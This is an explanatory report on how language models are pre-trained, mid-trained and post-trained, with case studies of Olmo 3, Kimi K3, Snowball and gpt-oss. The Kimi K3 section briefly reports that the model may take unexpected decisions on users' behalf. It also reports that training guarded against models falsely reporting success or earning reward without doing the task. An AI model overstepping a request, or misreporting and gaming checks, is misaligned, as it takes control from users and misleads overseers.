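# Pre-training and post-training in frontier AI models: what each contributes to capability and generalisation

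## What happens in pre-training, mid-training and post-training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers build these models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, in three stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the network learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained as an assistant. Mid-training continues this prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus. Post-training covers all later training, which teaches the model to answer questions, keep to formats, use software tools and work through problems whose answers a computer can check.

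Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He includes three methods in post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, preference training on human judgements of which response is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a common short account of how the stages divide the work. In this account, pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness, the software that supplies tools and runs them, lets the model apply it. This account is useful but contested, because it implies that post-training adds no new abilities.

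### Next-token prediction and log-perplexity

A model works on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential early study of how prediction improves with size, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The choice of vocabulary affects how many tokens a text takes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces to a vocabulary made for ordinary prose, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same computer code by about 30%.

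During pre-training the network assigns probabilities to each next token in a stretch of real text. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, so that the tokens which actually came next get slightly more probability. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to score the predictions. Suppose that every word is one token and that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

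| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The three logarithms average 2.23. That average is the model's log-perplexity on the sentence, also known as its cross-entropy loss, and pre-training consists of pushing it down over the whole corpus:

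log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of predicted tokens and xᵢ is the token that actually came next. Raising e to the power 2.23 gives the perplexity, about 9.3. Loosely, the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among nine equally likely tokens each time. Blind guessing over a vocabulary of 50,257 would give a log-perplexity of 10.8. Small differences count for more than they seem to: a fall of 0.1 means that the typical correct token gets about 10% more probability.

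Developers compute the figure on held-out text (text not used in training), because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorising it. Sebastian Raschka points out that two models with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) face different prediction problems on the same text, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Measuring loss per byte of text instead removes much of this difficulty. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and a model can give high probability to common phrasing while getting the facts wrong.

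Mid-training usually keeps this objective but changes the text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between the broad corpus and the specialised material of post-training. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much the choice of text can matter. A small model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its score was still 2.9% after training on another 400 billion tokens of general text, but rose to 19.1% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematical text.

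### Supervised fine-tuning

Give a base model the question "What is the capital of France?" and it may well carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?", as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter notes, because a list of questions is a plausible document. SFT changes this with example exchanges. The developer gathers prompts with good responses and sets each pair out in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. Training then uses the same loss as pre-training, with one change in what counts towards it:

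SFT loss = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens t in R

R is the set of tokens in the response, and |R| is the number of tokens in it. The prompt stays in the input, so the model still conditions its response on the prompt, but the developer masks the prompt's tokens so that they add nothing to the loss. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response. Without the mask, about 95% of the terms in the loss would come from the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to reproduce users' questions. The loss normally includes the token that ends the response, so the model learns when to stop.

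SFT also adjusts the model in much smaller steps than pre-training does. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and at 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, a thirtieth as much. Even so, in an exercise that the RLHF Book describes, a small OLMo base model goes from rambling and repeating the prompt to giving concise answers that end properly within a few hundred training steps. The training set holds roughly 10,000 examples, which is probably too few to teach the model much about the world. It more likely learned a manner of answering and drew on knowledge it already had from pre-training.

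Many pipelines add preference training, in which people or other models compare responses and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. The RLHF Book associates this step mostly with changes in style and a smaller gain in capability.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

SFT needs good responses for the model to copy, while RLVR needs only problems and an automatic check, such as a known final answer or a set of software tests. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers that of those below it.

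*DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its central quantity is the advantage of an attempt. If a group of G attempts earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If only the first of four attempts is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, so the push towards the correct attempt balances the combined push away from the three wrong ones.

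With a single reward at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct solution that includes a pointless detour reinforces the detour too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, which worked better. It used a trained reward model to score attempts, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from a rule-based verifier, as in RLVR. Both versions cap the benefit of changing a token's probability too far in one update, so that a few lucky attempts cannot change the model too much.

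An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt for this reason. When all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the group gives no training signal. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, more than 90% of groups of four attempts will contain no success. With 64 attempts per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, that falls to about 27%.

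*DeepSeekMath* also describes both SFT and reinforcement learning with a single formula, in which each update changes the log-probability of some tokens in proportion to a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed set of examples and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage, which may be negative. Reinforcement learning therefore has nothing to reward on a problem that the model never solves, but training on easier problems may change the weights in a way that helps it solve the harder one.

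Developers often also want to limit how far the model drifts during all this. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model assigned "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each before training, and assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the direction of the comparison matters. *DeepSeekMath* applies a penalty of 0.04 times the estimated divergence from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits the penalty.

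### Success in one attempt and in many

A model's answers vary, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. One attempt at a problem may fail where the next succeeds. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

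pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the probability that it fails in all of 128 independent tries is 0.98^128, or about 0.075. Its chance of solving the problem at least once therefore rises from 2% at k = 1 to about 92% at k = 128.

The exact value of p is unknown, and Chen and colleagues show that putting a measured success rate into this formula gives a biased result. Instead, they generate n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average this probability over the problems.

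The paper's own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100. If every problem had had a 28.8% success rate, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the rates must have varied widely. Three problems printed in the paper as examples have rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average score for a single attempt doesn't show this variation.

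A high pass@k is also less useful than it sounds, because somebody has to pick out the correct attempt. A further-tuned version of Codex produced a correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt with the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, that attempt was correct for 44.5%. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k, so Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning steps and its answer match the true solution.

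### Training compute

Any comparison between stages has to take account of what each one costs. The standard measure is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that a training run performs. A rule of thumb gives it to a fair approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4. Training on the 150 billion tokens of mathematical text in the DeepSeek experiment therefore took 6 × 1.3 billion × 150 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, which took 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,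 roughly two hundred times less.

The rule needs adjusting in a few cases. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these Epoch AI, a research group, counts only the active experts. The rule also leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* imply that this compute equals the rest when the text is twelve times as long as the network is wide, or about 49,000 tokens for a network 4,096 units wide. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model must first write the attempts it trains on. Writing takes 2 operations per parameter for each token and training takes 6, so an attempt used for one update takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token, not counting the scoring.

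### Trained tasks, new tasks and other domains

A better score after post-training can mean different things, depending on the test. The model may have improved on the tasks it trained on. It may have improved on new tasks of the same kind, including harder problems that require the same operations. Or it may have improved in another domain, such as law after training on mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues built artificial arithmetic problems to separate such cases. In one experiment, they pre-trained the base model only on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then tested it on problems with up to 20. Separately, they kept the arithmetic the same and changed the story around it, from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Real corpora don't allow such a clean separation, because nobody knows for certain what a base model's trillions of training tokens contain.

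Labels also vary from paper to paper. *DeepSeekMath* reports gains on "out-of-domain" tasks after reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, but those tasks were also mathematics. Training in one domain can reduce performance in a truly different one. When the small DeepSeek model was trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, the second stage lowered its score on the programming problems of Chen and colleagues from 25.0% to 12.2%.

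### Where does capability come from?

The central dispute is whether a finished model's capability comes mainly from the base model or from what its developers did to it afterwards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) sides with the base model, arguing that the varied methods of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He also published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that these have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

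The same figures can also support the opposite view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a given base-model log-perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast over time as it did at the open-weight frontier. The base model's loss therefore cannot explain a good deal of the progress.

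A narrower dispute is whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. *DeepSeekMath* found that it improved majority-vote answers but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which suggests that it brought out abilities already present. Zhang and colleagues cite several later papers that support this view and several that report real gains beyond what the base model could do. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, a single attempt is thirty times as likely to succeed, but pass@128 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. A user who wants one answer gains a new ability, while a researcher asking what the base model could already produce would say that training made an existing ability reliable. The substantive disagreement is about problems that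 the base model almost never solves. At a success rate of one in a million, 128 attempts have about a one in 8,000 chance of including a correct answer. If a model reliably solves such a problem after reinforcement learning, it has gained an ability that no practical amount of resampling would have found in the base model.

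## How does a laboratory turn a base model into a released one?

Most published recipes descend from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022. In his history of the field, Lambert divides the method into three steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on responses that people had written. It then trained a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between responses. Finally, it used PPO to raise the probability of responses that the reward model scored highly.

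A reward model turns comparisons into numbers. Under the usual assumption, if it gives two responses the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of preference. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The scores only stand in for human judgement, and they become less reliable as the model learns to write responses unlike any in the comparisons. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons and repeat the process.

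OpenAI brought the term "post-training" to public notice with GPT-4, when it credited a "post-training alignment process" with "improved performance on measures of factuality and adherence to desired behavior". In that sentence, OpenAI did not credit the process with any of GPT-4's skill at mathematics or programming. The 2024 recipes, such as those for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, kept the InstructGPT outline but had more stages, one of which was RLVR.

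DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, centred post-training on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first ran GRPO directly on a base model, without SFT, to make R1-Zero, and used that model to seed reasoning behaviour in the main run. The main run consisted of SFT on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a second round of SFT, and a last round of reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT used rejection sampling, in which developers draw many responses from a model, discard the ones that fail a check and fine-tune on the rest. The model that generated those examples was itself a product of the earlier reinforcement learning, so the second round of SFT depended on it.

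### Olmo 3: several models from one base

Few developers publish enough to let outsiders follow a model from raw text to release. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, did so for its Olmo 3 models, and released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger reasoning model went through six stages:

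| Stage | Data | Objective | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Next-token prediction | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs: mathematics, code, question answering, instructions, reasoning traces | Next-token prediction | About 1.5 days, with 512 GPUs for each run |
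| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens of long documents and mid-training data | Next-token prediction | About 1 day on 1,024 GPUs |
| SFT | Example responses with long reasoning traces | Prediction of the response | About 2 days, with 256 GPUs for each of four trial runs |
| Preference training | Pairs of contrasting responses | Direct preference optimisation | 18 hours for a set of trial runs, but several days in practice |
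| Reinforcement learning | Hard prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | Reward for the model's own attempts | About 5 days |

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training alone took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb for training compute. These figures exclude developing the recipe, which the team did beforehand on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

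Mid-training partly prepared the model for later stages. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the mix, and it judged candidate mixes by the quality of the resulting base model and how well that model responded to post-training. It also merged the weights of the two parallel runs into one model. The long-context stage then increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000, because a model needs a long context to write out long chains of reasoning.

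Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the work of InstructGPT's second and third steps without a separate reward model. For each prompt, it takes a preferred response w and a rejected response l, and minimises

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(w) − Δ(l)])

Here Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of response y since DPO began, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β is a small constant. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowers that of the other by 2, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so the model can learn from a pair in which neither response is especially good. Ettinger and colleagues report that this stage improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieved and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

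Post-training also took a lot of trial and error. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because, it says, the theory is less developed than for pre-training, particularly for reinforcement learning. Only one of the four SFT runs needed to succeed. After the first release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension used about 4,700 GPU-days, three times the total for the four SFT runs and nearly 12% of the total for pre-training.

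Ai2 made three kinds of model from the same base. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long trace of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through the same three kinds of post-training as Think (SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning), but with different data. Its SFT examples include calls to software functions, its preference pairs favour short responses, and reinforcement learning then improves its scores while keeping responses short. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which exists only at the smaller size, skips SFT and preference training, much as R1-Zero did. Ai2 built it for research and removed problems that overlapped with the base model's training text, so that gains could not come from questions the model had already seen. Think and Instruct share a base, so the difference in the length of their output must come from post-training.

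A comparison with OLMo 2, the previous generation, gives some idea of where the improvement came from. The scores below are percentages for the 32-billion-parameter models. "Finished" means OLMo 2 Instruct for the older generation and Olmo 3.1 Think for the newer one.

| Test | OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 finished | Olmo 3 base | Olmo 3 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.0 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 96.2 |
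| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 64.6 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (programming)* | 29.4 | 44.4 | 65.8 | 91.5 |

*The finished models took HumanEvalPlus, which checks the same problems with more tests.

On MATH, the base model improved by 13 points between generations and the finished model by 47. The difference between these gains is not a reliable measure of post-training's contribution. Olmo 3's base model was trained on reasoning traces during mid-training, which may have made the later stages more effective without raising the base model's score much. Ai2 also used separate test suites for base and finished models, so a gain measured from one to the other is only approximate.

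Factual recall, by contrast, declined between generations. The finished model's score on PopQA, a test of facts about little-known subjects, fell from 37.2% to 30.9%. The base models' scores also fell, from 79.1% to 75.3% on Jeopardy questions and from 51.4% to 49.0% on questions that people had typed into a search engine. At least part of the loss therefore probably occurred before post-training.

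Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3. It scores within a point of Olmo 3.1 Think on MATH but higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (67.3% against 57.5%). That fits the idea that knowledge comes from broad pre-training, but the two models score almost the same on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

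### Why the stages come in this order

Developers leave very long documents until near the end of base training, partly because each token takes more compute in a long text. Olmo 3's base training included them only in its last 100 billion tokens.

SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning because a model that almost never succeeds gives reinforcement learning little to work with. At a success rate of 2%, only about 8% of groups of four attempts give GRPO any training signal. If SFT raised the success rate to 30%, about 75% of groups would. Developers can skip SFT, as they did for R1-Zero and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, at least on problems that the base model sometimes solves. On this reasoning, SFT saves compute and also settles how responses should look before training starts to reward whatever works.

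Laboratories also make early decisions with later stages in mind. A model that generates text slowly is expensive to train with reinforcement learning. Open Athena chose parts of its Snowball model's architecture for fast generation before pre-training began. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K3 with low-precision weights from SFT onward so that the model would already be adapted to the rounding errors of cheaper, low-precision deployment (Kimi, 2026).

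### Kimi K3: a frontier-scale recipe

Moonshot's July 2026 technical report, *Kimi K3*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Its predecessor, K2, had 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Training K3 on the same number of tokens would have taken more than three times the compute. Moonshot says it also made training more efficient. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, K2's recipe needs about 2.5 times as much compute as K3's to reach the same loss on held-out data.

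Moonshot raised the length of the training text in four steps, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during the main part of pre-training and from 256,000 to 1 million in a final "cooldown" phase. A model can often predict the next token in a long text from the last few paragraphs, so Moonshot also shuffled and joined documents and sub-tasks so that the model could solve a task only by gathering information from throughout the text.

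Post-training began with SFT on a large set of instructions, weighted towards long tasks in which the model uses tools. Specialised models from earlier Kimi generations generated most of these examples, and Moonshot then checked them in several rounds, with the help of human annotators.

Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, general work with tools, and coding with tools) and three levels of effort. To control effort, it set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that went over it. It trained the version with the large budget first and then reduced the budget step by step, so that the model learned to solve the problem before it learned to do so with fewer tokens. Finally, Moonshot distilled the nine experts into a single model, which learned from its own outputs, with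 the matching expert scoring each token.

An automated pipeline produced some of the tasks for reinforcement learning. Software agents searched the web to extend a map of concepts, from broad fields such as chemistry down to narrow techniques. The pipeline then picked concepts from the map, retrieved real papers and code about them, and turned this material into tasks. For long tasks, Moonshot based the reward on the final state of the computer and ignored the model's own report of success. It also used two checking programs. One gave the model feedback while it worked, and a hidden one tested cases the model had not seen, which made it harder to earn the reward without doing the task. The whole project, including evaluation, used more than 51 million isolated virtual computers.

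This recipe caused two problems in the finished model. Kimi warned users that K3 may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when a request is ambiguous, which it attributed to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. It also warned that K3's output could become very unstable if a harness failed to return the model's earlier reasoning to it, because that reasoning had always been available in training. Both problems arise because the conditions of use differ from those of training, and a higher benchmark score wouldn't reveal either.

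Other developers used the same overall structure in 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Its developers selected 10 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion for pre-training, and later combined twelve specialist models into one. The model scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for the previous generation. Architecture, pre-training data and post-training all changed between the two generations, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the rise.

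### Snowball and repeated rounds

Published recipes tend to look tidy because they leave out failed attempts. Marin, an open development project, made most of its failed attempts public. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Open Athena, the non-profit-funded laboratory that works on Marin, trained and post-trained Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active. Pre-training used 10 trillion tokens, far more than usual for a model with that many active parameters. The base model beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the set of tests used for that earlier model, with a tenth of the compute.

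Feuer compares pre-training to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. The project made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code and reasoning behind each. The released version descends from 14 of them, joined by 15 connections. A simple sequence of stages would have fewer connections than models, but the team sometimes merged the weights of several checkpoints into one, which gave the result more than one parent. Besides merging, the team used SFT, RLVR and final-token preference optimisation, a form of preference training.

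Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation was better overall. Training that improves one skill can damage another, and the developer finds out only after testing the result. This is a practical reason to repeat stages, since another round of SFT or a merge with an older checkpoint may recover what was lost. The order of stages in a published recipe may therefore reflect these repairs as much as the original design.

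Developers also repeat the training because a better model produces better training data, as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 both illustrate. In Lambert's outline of modern post-training, the developer generates new responses in every round, scores them with a reward model or another language model, and trains on the result. Each round may also need harder problems once the model reliably solves the old ones.

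Open Athena had trouble finding such problems. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that the open-source software is immature compared with what the leading laboratories use. A web page can go into a pre-training corpus after filtering, but a reinforcement learning problem also needs a reliable way to check solutions, and often a working computer environment. Some new companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build their own systems. Open Athena instead developed its software publicly, starting from existing open-source frameworks. Ai2 released the prompts it used for Olmo 3, but the public supply is still small compared with the tens of millions of environments that Moonshot created.

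Snowball performed about as well as GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. Its average rank across the project's benchmarks was 8.13, against 8.93 for GPT-OSS, where lower is better. This difference is not statistically significant, as it would have had to exceed 4.14. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The shortage of data may explain part of that gap, but the project did not measure how much.

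### What the leading laboratories keep private

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their leading models. They do not release these models' weights, training data or intermediate checkpoints. They also do not disclose the number of parameters or training tokens, the order and length of the post-training stages, or the tasks and graders used for reinforcement learning. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are a partial exception, but they cover only base models. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the base and finished versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini to measure what post-training added.

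Open-weight models have some of the same gaps. Alibaba released no base version of Qwen 3 32B, and Moonshot published K3's weights and described how it collected the data, but kept the data itself. For the models whose size and token count are public, the rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the scale of pre-training:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
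|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Closed laboratories probably use similar general methods. OpenAI introduced the sequence from which the open recipes developed, and Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that combine specialists through distillation. But post-training's share of the work differs. It took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days, whereas Lambert cites an estimate that puts it at more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026.

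The tasks have also grown much longer. Lambert shows figures from one day of reinforcement learning at Microsoft AI, which he does not consider a frontier laboratory. The median attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns on a software engineering problem, but 7 minutes and a single turn on a mathematics or science problem. Much of the open research uses short mathematics problems, so its results may be a poor guide to training on long software engineering tasks.

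Olmo 3 and Snowball are therefore good evidence of what kind of change each stage makes, but much weaker evidence of how large that change becomes with private tasks and far more compute. Kimi K3 is closer in scale to the best closed models, and at launch its scores were near theirs on many tests, though unevenly. It scored 93.5% on GPQA, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 92.6%, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions, it scored 43.5% to Claude Fable 5's 53.3%. Outsiders cannot tell whether that ten-point gap comes from pre-training or post-training, because they don't have Anthropic's base model or training data.

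## What does training on a fixed output format change?

A base model trains on text in many layouts, but post-training uses mainly one, the chat template. The model then works best when its input is in that layout. Changing the layout can also change a test score as much as a round of training does, so a higher score after post-training may come partly from practice with the format.

### The chat template of gpt-oss

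OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes Harmony, the template OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a header that gives a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the role that comes first in that list. The assistant's messages also have a channel, which sets who should see them. Reasoning goes in the analysis channel, function calls usually go in the commentary channel, and the answer for the user goes in the final channel. OpenAI added special tokens for this format to an existing vocabulary, which brought the total to 201,088 tokens.

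OpenAI's developer guide, reproduced in Chinese translation as *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, includes the token IDs of a reply to a simple sum. The table below decodes that reply and adds a typical input before it. The last column follows the usual SFT rule of masking everything the model did not write.

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Written by | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages, with the date, the level of reasoning effort and any instructions | Varies | Software | No |
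| Start marker, the role "user", content marker, the question "What is 2 + 2?", end marker | Varies | Software | No |
| Start marker, the role "assistant" | 2 | Software | No |
| Channel marker, "analysis", content marker | 3 | Model | Yes |
| The reasoning: a restatement of the question, then "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." | 18 | Model | Yes |
| End marker | 1 | Model | Yes |
| Start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "final", content marker | 5 | Model | Yes |
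| The answer: "2 + 2 = 4." | 8 | Model | Yes |
| Marker for the end of the whole reply | 1 | Model | Yes |

Ten of the 36 tokens the model writes are format. The model learns to produce them through the same loss as the rest of the reply. The software relies on these tokens. It stops at the last marker and detects a tool call from a different one, which the cloud company Modal lists among Harmony's special tokens.

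In a longer conversation, the developer also has to decide which replies to train the model on. The *Chat Template Description* for XTuner, an open-source training library, explains that the library trains gpt-oss on only the last reply by default and deletes the reasoning from all earlier replies. OpenAI may have used different rules in its own training, but the deletion matches its instruction to developers to remove old reasoning from a conversation when running the model. Kimi K3 needs the earlier reasoning kept, because its output can become unstable when the harness leaves it out. A harness that suits one of these models could therefore damage the other's output.

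Even one word in the template can affect benchmark scores. A user of the smaller gpt-oss model reported on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the default template listed commentary as a valid channel even when a request contained no tools. The user removed that word and reran a benchmark that asks the model to write function calls as ordinary text. The score rose from 1.8% to 36.6% on simple Python calls and from 3.1% to 36.7% on simple requests collected from real use. On questions where the right response is to make no call at all, the score fell from 99.9% to 93.8%. The user attributed this drop to the model having often failed silently under the old template, which this part of the benchmark counts as correct. This is one person's test of one model, but the weights were the same in both runs, so the template must have caused most of a change that large.

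### Format comes first in fine-tuning

When every training example has the same format, learning that format is the quickest way to lower the loss. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, called the result format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task in which the model reads two sentences and answers "True" or "False" according to whether one follows from the other. After 300 training steps, they gave it trivia questions with one worked example in each prompt, and 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its attempts to translate English into German were also "True" or "False".

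To find out when the model learned the format, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data. The shuffled labels have no connection to the sentences, so this copy can teach the model only to answer "True" or "False". They then compared the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) from the real data and the shuffled data, using cosine similarity:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)

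Here g and h are the two gradients. A similarity of 1 means both push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. At the start of training the similarity was close to 1, so nearly all of the early learning was about format. After 400 steps it had dropped to about 0.2, and the model was learning something from the real data that it could not learn from the shuffled data.

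Their remedy, ProMoT, is meant to keep the format out of the model's own weights. The developer first freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Training teaches the format first, so the soft prompt should learn it. The soft prompt can also learn much of the task. On RTE, a soft prompt alone raised the score from 47.7% to 91.3%. The developer then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached. Because the prompt already supplies the format, the model needs to learn less of it. For any task with a different format, the developer removes the prompt.

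| Test | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
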